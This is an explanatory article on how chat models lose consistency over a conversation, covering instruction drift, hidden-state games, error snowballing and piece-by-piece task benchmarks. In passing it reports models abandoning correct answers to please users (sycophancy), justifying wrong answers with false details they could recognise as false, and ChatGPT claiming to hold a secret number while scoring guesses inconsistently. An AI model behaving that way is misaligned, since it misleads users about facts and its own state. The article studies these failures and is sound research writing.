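# Consistency of language models in conversation: drift, early errors and user trust

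## What users expect to stay fixed in a conversation, and how a model writes each reply

A chat model is a computer program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Its consistency in conversation is how well its later replies keep to the instructions, facts, roles and corrections that came earlier. Chat models often stop following instructions, change facts and abandon correct answers, and they score lower when testers reveal a task piece by piece instead of all at once.

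In an invented chat, a user asks for a week of dinners, says that one guest has a nut allergy, and wants every reply under 100 words. The model says it will leave out nuts and keep its replies short, and it gives a sensible plan for Monday. The user never withdraws either request, but the replies grow to 150 words by the fourth turn and 300 by the sixth, and in the seventh the model proposes pasta with walnut sauce for Sunday.

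A turn is one message from the user together with the model's reply. The context is all the text the model receives when it writes a reply, including its own earlier replies. A direction is anything set earlier that the user expects to hold, such as the word limit or the allergy. Drift is a gradual departure from a direction without an explicit reversal, such as the slow increase in the length of the replies. The walnut sauce in the Sunday recipe is a contradiction, because it is incompatible with the promise to leave out nuts.

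### Five expectations, and where they come from

Users expect at least five kinds of thing to last:

- An instruction stays in force until the user lifts it.
- Facts and the state of a task carry forward. Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, gives the example of a scheduling assistant that confirms "Bob is not on Tuesday" and should therefore never put Bob on Tuesday later.
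- The model's own statements bind it. *Is Incoherence Surprising?* (2021) turned this into a test for dialogue models: two speakers may disagree but one speaker should not contradict themselves, so a contradictory line ought to be less probable to the model when it comes from the same speaker.
- The persona holds, meaning the character that the model presents, whether its default assistant character or a role that the user assigned. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, use "persona drift" for a gradual move away from the personality that the provider specified.
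- An answer survives a challenge that brings nothing new. If the user only asks "are you sure?", a correct answer should still stand afterwards.

People bring these expectations from conversations with other people, and theorists of dialogue have described them explicitly. In 1970, the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed that each party to an argument has a commitment store, a public record of what that party has asserted or conceded, whether or not they privately believe it. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) describes a modern version in which some moves add a statement to the speaker's own store, one move also adds it to a shared store of agreements, and a "retract" move removes it.

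Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe developed the idea in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), where a central problem is when a speaker may withdraw a commitment. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025) follows them in treating conversation as a process of making commitments, including to what an utterance implies in context as well as what it literally means. On that view, "I'll leave out nuts" commits the speaker to leaving walnuts out of Sunday's sauce, though nobody had mentioned Sunday or walnuts. Conversation also creates obligations. In *Discourse Obligations in Dialogue Processing*, Traum and Allen used these to explain why an answer follows a question, which they thought the speakers' goals and intentions alone did not explain well.

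In 1991 the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that speakers take themselves to share. Speakers look for evidence, such as a nod, an "okay" or a fitting next remark, that the other person has understood them well enough for the purpose at hand. The model's statement that it will leave out nuts is this kind of evidence, so a user who reads it will reasonably treat the matter as settled. Between people, that inference is usually safe because the listener has stored the fact in memory.

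### How a model writes a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given the whole context, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The system then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and repeats this until the reply is complete. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chat as this loop with the user's messages inserted between replies, so the context grows as the conversation goes on.

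The formula is the softmax function. In the notation of *The Token Not Taken* (2026), if *z* is the list of scores and *T* a setting named temperature, the probability of token *i* is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example in which a model continues "The dog chased" using a toy vocabulary of three tokens. "Cat" scores 2.0, "ball" 1.0 and "car" 0.1. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the model picks a word other than "cat" about one time in three. Halving the temperature raises the probability of "cat" to 0.86 (the paper prints 0.90, an arithmetic error). At temperature 2, the probabilities are closer together, at 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19.

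Replies are not quite repeatable even at temperature 0, when the system always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services still return different texts for the same request at this setting. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the number of requests the servers process together varies with their load, and this changes the results. Developers also cannot always adjust the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove the parameter whenever the model's reasoning is switched on.

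A model whose replies are repeatable can still be inconsistent. At a fixed temperature of 0, the same context gives the same reply, but the context changes by the next turn, and nothing in the formula compares the new reply with the old ones. Earlier statements affect the new reply only by raising or lowering the scores of possible next tokens. After a mention of a nut allergy, for example, "walnut" may become very improbable, but no rule makes it impossible.

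### What the next reply can draw on

The model keeps nothing between turns. OpenAI describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless", so a chat application must resend the earlier messages each time or use a service that does so. The model's weights, the numbers produced by training, do not change during a chat. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) examines the other places where information might persist. Servers cache intermediate results to save work, but everything in the cache is computed from text already processed, so it holds no record of a "decision" that the model never wrote as a token. The memory features of products like ChatGPT store facts about the user across chats and are poorly suited to holding the working state of one conversation.

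That leaves the context, which usually opens with a system prompt (instructions from the developer that the user does not see) and continues with the messages and replies in order. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, defines the context window as all the text that a model can refer to when it generates a response, including the response itself. These windows are now large, at a million tokens for Claude Fable 5 and, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, 1,050,000 for that model. When a conversation outgrows the window, a chat application may drop the oldest text first, or the provider's servers may replace the early part with a summary, so an instruction from the first message can vanish or lose its exact wording.

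This cannot explain the walnut sauce, because seven turns about dinner come to a few thousand tokens at most, and the allergy was still in the context when the model wrote the recipe. But a model can fail to use a fact that is in its context. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the token count grows, which engineers call "context rot".

The biggest change in practice has been in the handling of reasoning text. A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate thinking before it answers, and the user normally sees a summary of that thinking or none of it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the time of GPT-5.5, describes a service that carries messages and replies from turn to turn but discards the reasoning. From GPT-5.6 on, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, reasoning from earlier turns stays available unless the developer chooses otherwise. Anthropic keeps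 it by default from Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 onward, and removes it on older Opus and Sonnet models and on every Haiku model. Two models can therefore show the user identical transcripts even though only one of them has access to its earlier reasoning when it writes the next reply. Experiments from 2025 and earlier mostly concern models without that access.

### The object that nobody chose

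Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this consequence with the game of twenty questions. A person asks a chat model to think of an object without naming it, then asks yes-or-no questions. A human player would pick an object and remember it, but the model doesn't pick one. It produces each answer to fit the earlier ones, and each answer narrows the set of objects that are still possible. If the person gives up and asks what the object was, the model names one that fits. If the person then regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which could not happen if it had settled on an object at the start. Shanahan and colleagues point out in a footnote that the remedy is to have the model write down its choice, either in a hidden monologue or in coded form in the visible chat.

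Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) turned the argument into a proof in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. If the visible pattern in a game of Hangman is "_a_e", the secret word could be "game" or "late". When the player guesses M, the host must fill it in if the word is "game" and refuse it if the word is "late". A model that has only the public conversation receives the same text in both cases, so its probabilities for the reply are the same in both cases and can't be right for both words. Whether the word is "game" or "late" stays open until the model samples its reply.

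They also tested this by copying a Hangman conversation into separate branches after four turns. In one branch they asked for the secret word, and in the others they asked the model to confirm or deny each of five candidates that fitted the clues. To pass, the model had to confirm the word it had revealed and deny the rest. Four open-weight models (two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Qwen3) played 50 games apiece. They passed between 2% and 12% of the time when the researchers discarded each turn's reasoning, and between 82% and 98% when all the reasoning stayed in the context. In a second task, where the model plays a patient with a hidden illness for a medical student to diagnose, keeping the reasoning helped less evenly, and one model still passed only 16% of the time. A model needs a place to write the secret, but it also has to write it there and stick to it.

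A model's new answer doesn't always fit all its earlier ones, although the twenty-questions account assumes that it does. In November 2026 Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls-and-Cows with ChatGPT Voice, in which the host picks a five-digit number and scores each guess by how many digits are right and how many of those are in the right place. ChatGPT claimed to have a number every time, but in every game its scores became contradictory, first doing so between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game its first six answers left only one possible number, 73685. The testers guessed it, and ChatGPT told them that only two digits were right. The games were played in Turkish on one ChatGPT account on a single day, so they don't give a reliable failure rate, but the transcripts are public and the arithmetic is easy to check.

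In simulated guessing games, a host with no secret that takes proper account of the history on 95% of turns still contradicts itself in 12% of games. A host that does so on every turn never contradicts itself, and the player cannot tell it from an honest host by how the games go, since both take 5.92 guesses on average. A run of consistent answers is therefore weak evidence that anything was fixed in advance.

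The secret number differs from the nut allergy because the allergy was in the context all along. It is more like anything a user assumes the model has decided but has not written down, such as the ending of a story after its first chapter, or the ranking behind a recommendation. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) extend the point to character. They describe a model as holding a range of possible characters that fit the conversation so far, and say that the conversation can extend or overwrite the short sketch in the system prompt. Murray Shanahan repeats the idea in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025). The idea is a way of describing behaviour, and Shanahan and colleagues (2023) take no position on whether anything inside the model corresponds to such characters.

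### Consistency, correctness and revision

A model can give consistent answers that are wrong. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup and which cannot look anything up. Asked for the reigning champions, it answers France. It could repeat that answer in every turn and get a perfect consistency score. A model that said France in one turn and Argentina in the next would score lower, even though its second answer was correct. Testers like consistency partly because they can measure it without an answer key, but this also means that a high score is not evidence that the answers are true.

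Drift and contradiction are also different failures, though researchers define the terms differently. Kawada kept a formal record of every constraint in scheduling, seating and logic puzzles that unfold over four to ten turns. In that study, "contradiction" means that no answer can satisfy the whole record, and "drift" means that the record can be satisfied but the model's answer breaks it. After a repair procedure had fed errors back to the model, 98% to 100% of the remaining failures were drift in this sense. The design favours that result, because the puzzle generator adds only constraints that fit the earlier ones. The record can become impossible to satisfy only if the model misreads a constraint or adds one of its own. This kind of "drift" can also be abrupt. If the model confirms that Bob is not on Tuesday and then puts him on Tuesday, Kawada's definition counts the error as drift,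 but it is a contradiction in the sense used for the dinner chat.

A model should change its answer when there is new information, a better argument or a real error in what it said before. If the user reports that the guest can eat almonds after all, the menu should change, and a model that detects its own mistake should withdraw it. Dropping a correct answer merely because the user has expressed doubt is unjustified. Moving to the user's view without new evidence or argument is usually called sycophancy. If the model changes its answer without acknowledging the earlier one, the user is left with two incompatible claims, even when the second is right.

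An open correction in a chat does less than a retraction in Hamblin's scheme, which deletes the statement from the store. The old statement normally stays in the context, followed by the correction, and the model uses both each time it writes a reply.

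## Why one early error leads to more within a single answer

A single answer can contain dozens of factual claims, and each claim stays in the context while the model writes the next one. The simplest theory of how errors build up ignores this. It assumes that each step (a token, a claim or a line of arithmetic) has the same probability *p* of being correct, whatever happened earlier, and that one mistake ruins the whole task.

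### The constant-error formula

If the model gets one step right with probability *p*, it gets two right with probability *p* × *p*, and *t* steps in a row with probability $p^t$. To find the length *H* at which the chance of a perfect run falls to some level *s*, set $p^H = s$ and take logarithms of both sides:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses "horizon length" for the number of steps a model can complete before its chance of having made no errors falls to a chosen level. If that level is 50%, a model that gets 99% of steps right has a horizon of about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has a horizon of about 693. When accuracy is close to 100%, this horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a model with a tenth of the errors has a horizon about ten times as long.

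In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued from these assumptions that language models are "doomed" on long outputs. Sinha and colleagues are more hopeful because, under the same formula, raising *p* by less than one percentage point can make tasks ten times longer feasible.

The assumptions fit poorly with how models behave. At 99.9% accuracy per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be error-free 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1% of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that models write coherent text over many pages and often correct themselves midway. It proposes that a few key tokens account for nearly all the risk of error, while grammar and context make the others almost certain. If only 50 of the 1,000 tokens are risky, each with an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of an error-free answer rises from 37% to 95%.

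Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested the formula on repetitive tasks such as adding long numbers and reversing lists. They used about 200,000 prompts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and found that a constant, independent error rate fits the results poorly. In their alternative, small inaccuracies in attention (the mechanism by which a model weighs different parts of its context) add up over a long task and produce a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and a count *q* of the plausible ways to go wrong. For *q* = 2 it reduces to

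$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

where *c* is the length of the task. Suppose that accuracy is 50% at 69 steps under both theories. At half that length, this formula gives 94% and the constant-error formula 71%. At twice the length they give 16% and 25%. Accuracy therefore stays high for longer and then drops faster. The two-number formula fitted most of the tasks well, though it failed completely on one.

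Snowballing means that an early false claim makes further false claims in the same answer more likely. Errors can be correlated without snowballing, since noise from a long input could produce several wrong tokens without any of them causing another.

### How a wrong token becomes a premise

One error can also lead directly to another, because each new token becomes part of the context for the rest of the answer. Suppose a user asks whether 9677 is prime, which it is, and the model begins with "No". People usually follow a statement like "No, 9677 is not prime" with a pair of factors, but any pair the model gives will be wrong because 9677 has none.

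Training encourages models to build on their early errors. For most of its training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, where sentences usually support the ones before them. After a wrong answer, a justification therefore fits the context better than a sudden reversal. The model learns from text that people wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes, a mismatch researchers call exposure bias. Sinha and colleagues give a similar explanation for errors that carry over from one turn to the next. Common evaluations add to the problem by rewarding a guess over an admission of ignorance.

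Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, built three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions to provoke this behaviour. In the first set, the model had to say whether a number was prime, and every number was. In the second, it had to say whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. Each question in the third set listed 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, and the model had to say whether a traveller could get from one city to another, which was never possible. The prime and flight questions take several steps to answer, and theoretical results suggest that a model cannot do those steps while computing a single token if the problem is large enough. Yet ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) opened with "Yes" or "No" 98% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 96% of the time.

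ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 83%, and both then justified their wrong answers with false details. For example, GPT-4 supported its claim that 9677 is not prime by saying that it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. The researchers then asked the same model about each false detail in a new session, such as whether 13 is a factor of 9677. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%, so a lack of knowledge alone cannot explain most of them.

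The 67% is an average of results that range from 37% of ChatGPT's false factors to 97% of its false flights. (The printed counts for the senators, 98 of 153, come to 64%, but the average uses 69%.) The prime numbers are the weakest part of the evidence, because a model that leaned towards "no" would wrongly deny that a number was prime and then rightly deny that 13 divides it. That leaning cannot explain the results for senators and flights, where the wrong answer was "yes" and the right reply to the later check was "no". Because all the questions in each set have the same correct answer, GPT-4's error rate of 83% does not show how accurate it is on an ordinary mixture of questions.

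When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the question, errors fell from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. Raising the temperature made almost no difference. A reasoning model works through the question before it answers, so this problem mainly affects older models and models with reasoning switched off. Snowballing can still happen when a model works step by step, because a false intermediate step can cause errors in later ones. GPT-4 made 58 errors when it worked this way, and it could recognise the false claim in 55 of them.

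### How much one false claim raises the chance of another

Zhang and colleagues chose questions that make a wrong start likely. In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (July 2026), Chakrabarti looked for the effect in ordinary factual writing. The study used open-weight models from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and reasoning switched off. Claude split each answer into separate claims and used web search to mark each claim as supported or unsupported. "True" and "false" are shorthand for those two labels here.

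Chakrabarti then compared claims that followed a false claim with claims that followed a true one. A model that has no information about a topic will produce many false claims in a row even if the earlier ones don't cause the later ones, so the main comparison uses only answers that contain both true and false claims.

| Qwen3 model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Relative risk | Difference |
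|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

The relative risk rises with every step up in model size, but the difference in percentage points stays at about 20 from the model with 1.7 billion parameters upwards. Above that size, the relative risk grows because the larger models make fewer false claims after true ones.

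A simple chain with two states, true and false, shows what these rates mean over a long answer. Take the figures for Qwen3-8B: a claim is false with probability 0.29 after a true claim and 0.29 × 1.71 = 0.496 after a false one. In the long run, the share of false claims *f* must satisfy

$$f = 0.29\,(1-f) + 0.496\,f$$

which gives *f* = 0.365. If errors were independent, the share would be 29%. Runs of consecutive false claims would last 2.0 claims on average instead of 1.4.

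The effect of an error fades quickly in this chain. A false claim makes the next claim 21 percentage points more likely to be false, the one after that 4 points and the third 1 point. Altogether, it adds an average of about a quarter of a false claim to the rest of the answer. Errors therefore come in short clusters that do not keep growing, which makes "snowball" a misleading image.

Even this may overstate the effect, since neighbouring claims are often about the same obscure matter, such as where someone studied and when they graduated. If the model knows little about a person's education, it may get both wrong without one error causing the other. Differences between whole topics clearly matter a lot. When Chakrabarti included all answers, not just the mixed ones, the relative risk for Qwen3-8B was 2.85.

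### Measuring disagreement with a stronger model

To find a cause, Chakrabarti compared each model with a stronger one, the "oracle", usually the largest in the same family. For any candidate next token *x*, the disagreement between them is

$$\delta(x) = \ln p_M(x) - \ln p_O(x)$$

where $p_M$ is the model's probability for that token and $p_O$ is the oracle's. A positive δ means that the model rates the token more highly than the oracle does. If the candidates are weighted by the model's own probabilities, the average of δ² splits exactly into two parts:

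$$E[\delta^2] = \big(E[\delta]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\delta]$$

Chakrabarti calls the average disagreement, E[δ], the bias. It equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. The variance, which Chakrabarti calls risk, measures how much the disagreement differs between candidates.

Suppose a model must choose between two birth years and gives each a probability of 0.5, while the oracle gives 1942 a probability of 0.9 and 1943 a probability of 0.1. Then δ is −0.59 for 1942 and 1.61 for 1943. The average is 0.51, so the squared bias is 0.26 and the variance is 1.21. Most of the error is variance because it depends on which year the model draws. Once the model has written "1943", the rest of the biography is conditioned on that year. In Chakrabarti's account, this is how variance at one token becomes bias at later ones.

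Some of the measurements fit this account. At the first false claim in an answer, both the disagreement and the model's own uncertainty jump. The uncertainty falls halfway back within one token, while the standard deviation of δ takes three to five tokens to do so, which is still only a few words. For Qwen3-8B, that standard deviation rose from 0.75 before the false claim to a peak of 1.51, then settled at 0.82. Variance also makes up a larger share of the squared error in larger models (49% at 14B against 31% at 1.7B), but only because bias shrinks faster than variance as models grow.

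At temperature 0, where no random draw takes place, the relative risk on a subset of 32 prompts was 2.05 for the 1.7B model and 2.14 for the 4B model, higher than at temperature 1. These results fit poorly with the theory because they suggest that snowballing does not need random sampling, though sampling may contribute to it.

### The attempt to break the chain

Chakrabarti also intervened while the models were writing. The oracle ran alongside the smaller model, and whenever the smaller model badly underrated the oracle's favourite token, the procedure replaced its next-token probabilities with

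$$q(x) \propto p_M(x)\, e^{-\lambda(\delta(x)-\mu)^2 + \nu\,\delta(x)}$$

Here μ is the average disagreement. The λ term makes a token less likely the further its δ lies from that average, and the ν term keeps the average unchanged. The intervention thus reduces the variance without changing the bias at that step.

False claims in the rest of the answer fell by between 35% and 74% in six models from the three families. For Qwen3-8B, the share of false claims dropped from 35% to 13%. The answers stayed the same length and contained about as many claims, so the drop was not simply due to more cautious answers. Increasing the variance did not help the Qwen3 and OLMo-3 models, which suggests that disturbing the text was not enough on its own.

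These are best-case figures. Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and the Qwen3 and OLMo-3 tests started from only about 20 answers per model. The procedure also needs a stronger model to rate every candidate token, and anyone with such a model could usually have it write the answer instead. The procedure changed 16 to 48 tokens in answers of about 255 tokens, so it could have prevented each false claim separately, without breaking any link between them.

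A narrower test changed only the tokens between one false claim and the next, which prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. These figures don't by themselves show a causal link, because Chakrabarti had selected answers in which the second claim was false, so almost any resampling would make some of them true. After a false claim, the next claim from Qwen3-8B is true about half the time anyway, and the intervention prevented only 33% to 39% of that model's second errors. A comparison with plain resampling would show whether reducing the variance prevents any more errors.

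### Why entropy-based detectors miss the later errors

Many tools for detecting false claims rely on entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the alternatives. Entropy depends only on the model's own probabilities, so it can be the same whether they differ greatly from the oracle's or match them exactly. In the example of the two birth years, entropy is 0.69. It would still be 0.69 if the oracle also gave each year a probability of 0.5, although the variance of δ would then be zero.

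Chakrabarti tested semantic entropy, an error detector that samples many answers to one prompt and measures how much they differ in meaning. False claims that directly followed another false claim scored 28% to 34% lower than the first false claim in a series of them. These later claims were almost four times as common as the first ones, so the detector was weakest on the type of error that occurred most.

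The scores may be low for the simpler reason that the detector treats the other answers as agreeing when none of them mentions the claim. It checked whether 25 other answers to the same prompt supported a claim, contradicted it or had no bearing on it. If the model invents a detail that no other answer mentions, all 25 are classed as having no bearing, and the detector records perfect agreement. The comparison also leaves out true claims, so it does not give the share of false claims that the detector would catch in practice.

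### Are bigger models less reliable?

Chakrabarti measures degradation as the rise in the rate of false claims from the start of an answer to its end, divided by the rate at the start. A low starting rate therefore makes any rise look large. On LongFact++, a set of 401 open-ended prompts, degradation is 97% for Qwen3-8B and 153% for Qwen3-32B, but the larger model starts from a much lower rate, 11.1% against 21.2%. The first sentence of Chakrabarti's abstract, "Bigger language models are less reliable", rests on this measure.

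The rate at the end of the answer is the starting rate multiplied by one plus the degradation. This is about 42% for Qwen3-8B (21.2% × 1.966) and about 28% for Qwen3-32B (11.1% × 2.528). The table shows the same calculation for every Qwen3 model and for two more sets of prompts, FActScore (64 biographies) and WildHallucinations (48 subjects from real users' chats).

| Qwen3 model | LongFact++, start → end | FActScore, start → end | WildHallucinations, start → end |
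|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63% → 72% | 97% → 99% | 89% → 92% |
| 1.7B | 38% → 57% | 90% → 95% | 66% → 88% |
| 4B | 27% → 49% | 67% → 92% | 59% → 82% |
| 8B | 21% → 42% | 42% → 69% | 50% → 87% |
| 14B | 19% → 34% | 16% → 36% | 54% → 70% |
| 32B | 11% → 28% | 14% → 45% | 45% → 85% |

On LongFact++, the larger models make fewer false claims at both the start and the end of the answer. On FActScore, the rate of false claims at the end falls as models grow to 14B and is higher again at 32B, though the margins of error overlap. On WildHallucinations, the rate at the end rises and falls with model size, and the largest model does only slightly better than the smallest. The larger of the two OLMo-3 models makes fewer false claims at the end than the smaller one on all three sets. The headline is therefore wrong if it is read as describing how often bigger models make false claims.

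False claims become more common towards the end of an answer in nearly every model, and in larger models the opening is a poorer guide to the ending. On LongFact++, most of the first few claims from Qwen3-0.6B are false, so a reader who checks them will expect no better later. With Qwen3-32B, about one in nine of the first few claims is false, but this rises to more than one in four towards the end, which a reader who checked only the opening may not expect.

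### When an early error does little harm

Errors can become more common towards the end of an answer without earlier errors causing them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies of different lengths, and the share of correct facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. They then falsified the first sentence, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let the model continue. This made almost no difference to the later sentences, in which 91.2% of the facts were correct, compared with 90.8% when the first sentence was left alone.

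GPT-4o's errors clustered slightly. The correlation between errors in consecutive facts was about 0.1, and it was close to zero for facts further apart. In the two-state chain for Qwen3-8B, the correlation is 0.21 for the next claim and 0.04 for the one after. The two papers reach opposite conclusions about snowballing, but in both, the correlation is modest between neighbouring claims and soon disappears.

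Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the model running out of facts it has learned well. GPT-4o's error rate was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher when it wrote 400 words about one part of a person's life than when it divided the 400 words between two parts. Chakrabarti found that false claims also increase in answers about subjects with a Wikipedia page, but the same explanation could still apply, because a model can run out of such facts even about a famous person.

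The kind of error also matters. A model that gets an actor's date of birth wrong can still list his films correctly, since they are the same whether he was born in 1942 or 1943. However, if the model wrongly says that 9677 is not prime, it can take back its answer, but any justification it gives for that answer will be false.

Reasoning models often recover from an error. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine open-weight models partway through their reasoning on problems that all nine could solve. They inserted a wrong step or an invented fact, then sampled eight continuations. In most conditions, the majority of continuations reached the right answer for nearly every problem. Smaller models recovered less well, and errors near the start did more damage than later ones.

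Recovery usually began with an expression of doubt such as "Wait". When the researchers rewrote the earlier reasoning in a more assertive style without changing its content, expressions of doubt became about half as common and the models got more answers wrong. Recovery also required more reasoning, which was 11% to 21% longer after an invented fact in seven of the nine models and far longer in the other two.

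Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, got much worse results with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They inserted a complete wrong solution, written by a weaker model and ending in a wrong answer, rather than a single false step. All the models did much worse than when they solved the problem from scratch, and a prompt to think again helped but did not restore their accuracy. Much of the difference between inserting a single false step and a complete wrong solution may arise because a model with mostly sound reasoning in its context can check a false step against it.

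Both experiments judged recovery by the final answer, but a model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues found that some of the correct answers models reached step by step depended on invalid steps. *PHRBench* (2026) therefore gives separate scores for how a reply handles a false statement in its context and for whether its final answer is right.

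## Experiments that give a task to the model piece by piece

In a conversation, people often begin with a rough request and add the details over several messages, so the model may answer before it has the information it needs. To measure the effect, researchers split a task with a known answer into pieces. They compare the model's score when it receives the pieces one at a time with its score when it receives everything at once.

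*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports the main experiment of this kind, which found an average performance drop of 39%. The paper won a Best Paper Award at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, according to Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*, the web page for its public code.

### How the test works

In the first version of the paper, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) illustrate the method with a school maths problem. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60 for a fight with his sister. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the first message contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready. The other four messages add that he is going to fight his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt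 every 15 minutes. If a model answers just before the message about melting, its answer will probably be three hours.

The researchers call the pieces "shards" and a task presented this way a "sharded task". GPT-4o drafted the pieces, and the researchers reviewed and edited every task by hand. The first piece always states the goal, and the others make sense in any order.

In most of the tasks, a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, simulates the user. It has all the pieces, and after each reply it picks the one that best fits the conversation and rewords it slightly. For example, if the model under test asks how fast Jay works, the simulated user can reply with that detail. The simulated user should reveal at most one piece per turn, and the model under test isn't told that more details are coming. Whenever a reply contains an answer, the program extracts and scores it. The conversation ends when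 an answer is correct or the pieces run out. The researchers checked a sample of conversations by hand and found that the simulator's mistakes had disadvantaged the model under test in fewer than 2% of them.

Laban and colleagues compared three conditions:

- Full: the model receives the original task in one message.
- Concatenated: the model receives all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list. The wording is the same as in the split version, so a low score here would mean that the rewording itself had caused problems.
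- Sharded: the model receives one piece per turn.

The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools such as a music player, solving maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising about 20 documents with citations. Each task had 90 to 120 examples. The researchers tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran every example ten times in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. Each conversation used fewer than 20,000 tokens, so the models' errors were not due to unusually long contexts.

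### Average performance, aptitude and unreliability

Ten runs of the same example show whether a model always fails on it or fails only some of the time. From the scores $S_1, \dots, S_N$, which range from 0 to 100, Laban and colleagues calculate three numbers:

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i \qquad A = \mathrm{percentile}_{90}(S) \qquad U = \mathrm{percentile}_{90}(S) - \mathrm{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

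*P* is the average performance. *A* is the aptitude, the score the model reaches in its best runs. *U* is the unreliability, the gap in score between its best and worst runs.

Suppose a model summarises the same documents ten times. With everything in one message, it scores 70, 70, 80, 85, 85, 90, 90, 90, 95 and 95. The average is 85, the aptitude 95 and the unreliability 25. With the documents spread over several turns, it scores 20, 20, 30, 40, 55, 60, 70, 75, 90 and 90. The average falls to 55 and the unreliability rises to 70, but the aptitude falls only to 90. At its best, the model does the task almost as well as before, but a user who has only one conversation might get any score from 20 to 90.

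These measures give odd results on four of the six tasks, where a run scores either 0 or 100. A model that solves such an example in seven runs out of ten has an average of 70, but its aptitude and unreliability are both 100. On these tasks, high unreliability means that there are many examples that the model solves in some runs and fails in others. If it solved 70% of the examples every time and never solved the rest, its average would still be 70, but its aptitude would be 70 and its unreliability 0.

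### How the 39% is formed

Every model scored lower in the sharded condition than in the full condition on every task. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

| Task | Full | Sharded | Share kept | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 72.6 | 75% | 24.0 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 46.0 | 49% | 47.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 62.9 | 66% | 31.8 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 28.6 | 52% | 26.0 |
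| Maths | 91.7 | 70.7 | 77% | 21.0 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 13.3 | 50% | 13.2 |
| Average | 76.2 | 49.0 | 61.8% | 27.2 |

Laban and colleagues divide the sharded score by the full score for each of the six tasks and average the results. GPT-4.1 keeps 61.8% of its performance by this measure. The average for all 15 models is 61%, which gives the drop of 39%.

The drop is smaller in percentage points, because a fall from 26.5 to 13.3 on the summaries, for example, is only 13 points but counts as a loss of half. GPT-4.1 loses 27 points on average. The 39% is therefore not the share of conversations that go wrong. The paper's introduction also mentions a fall from 90% to 65%, but these can't be averages over all six tasks, since no model averaged above 79 in the full condition.

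In the concatenated condition, the models kept about 95% of their full performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. This figure is high partly because the researchers had discarded any example that scored below 80% of the original when its pieces came in one message. The sharded drop is about 36% when measured against the concatenated condition instead of the full one.

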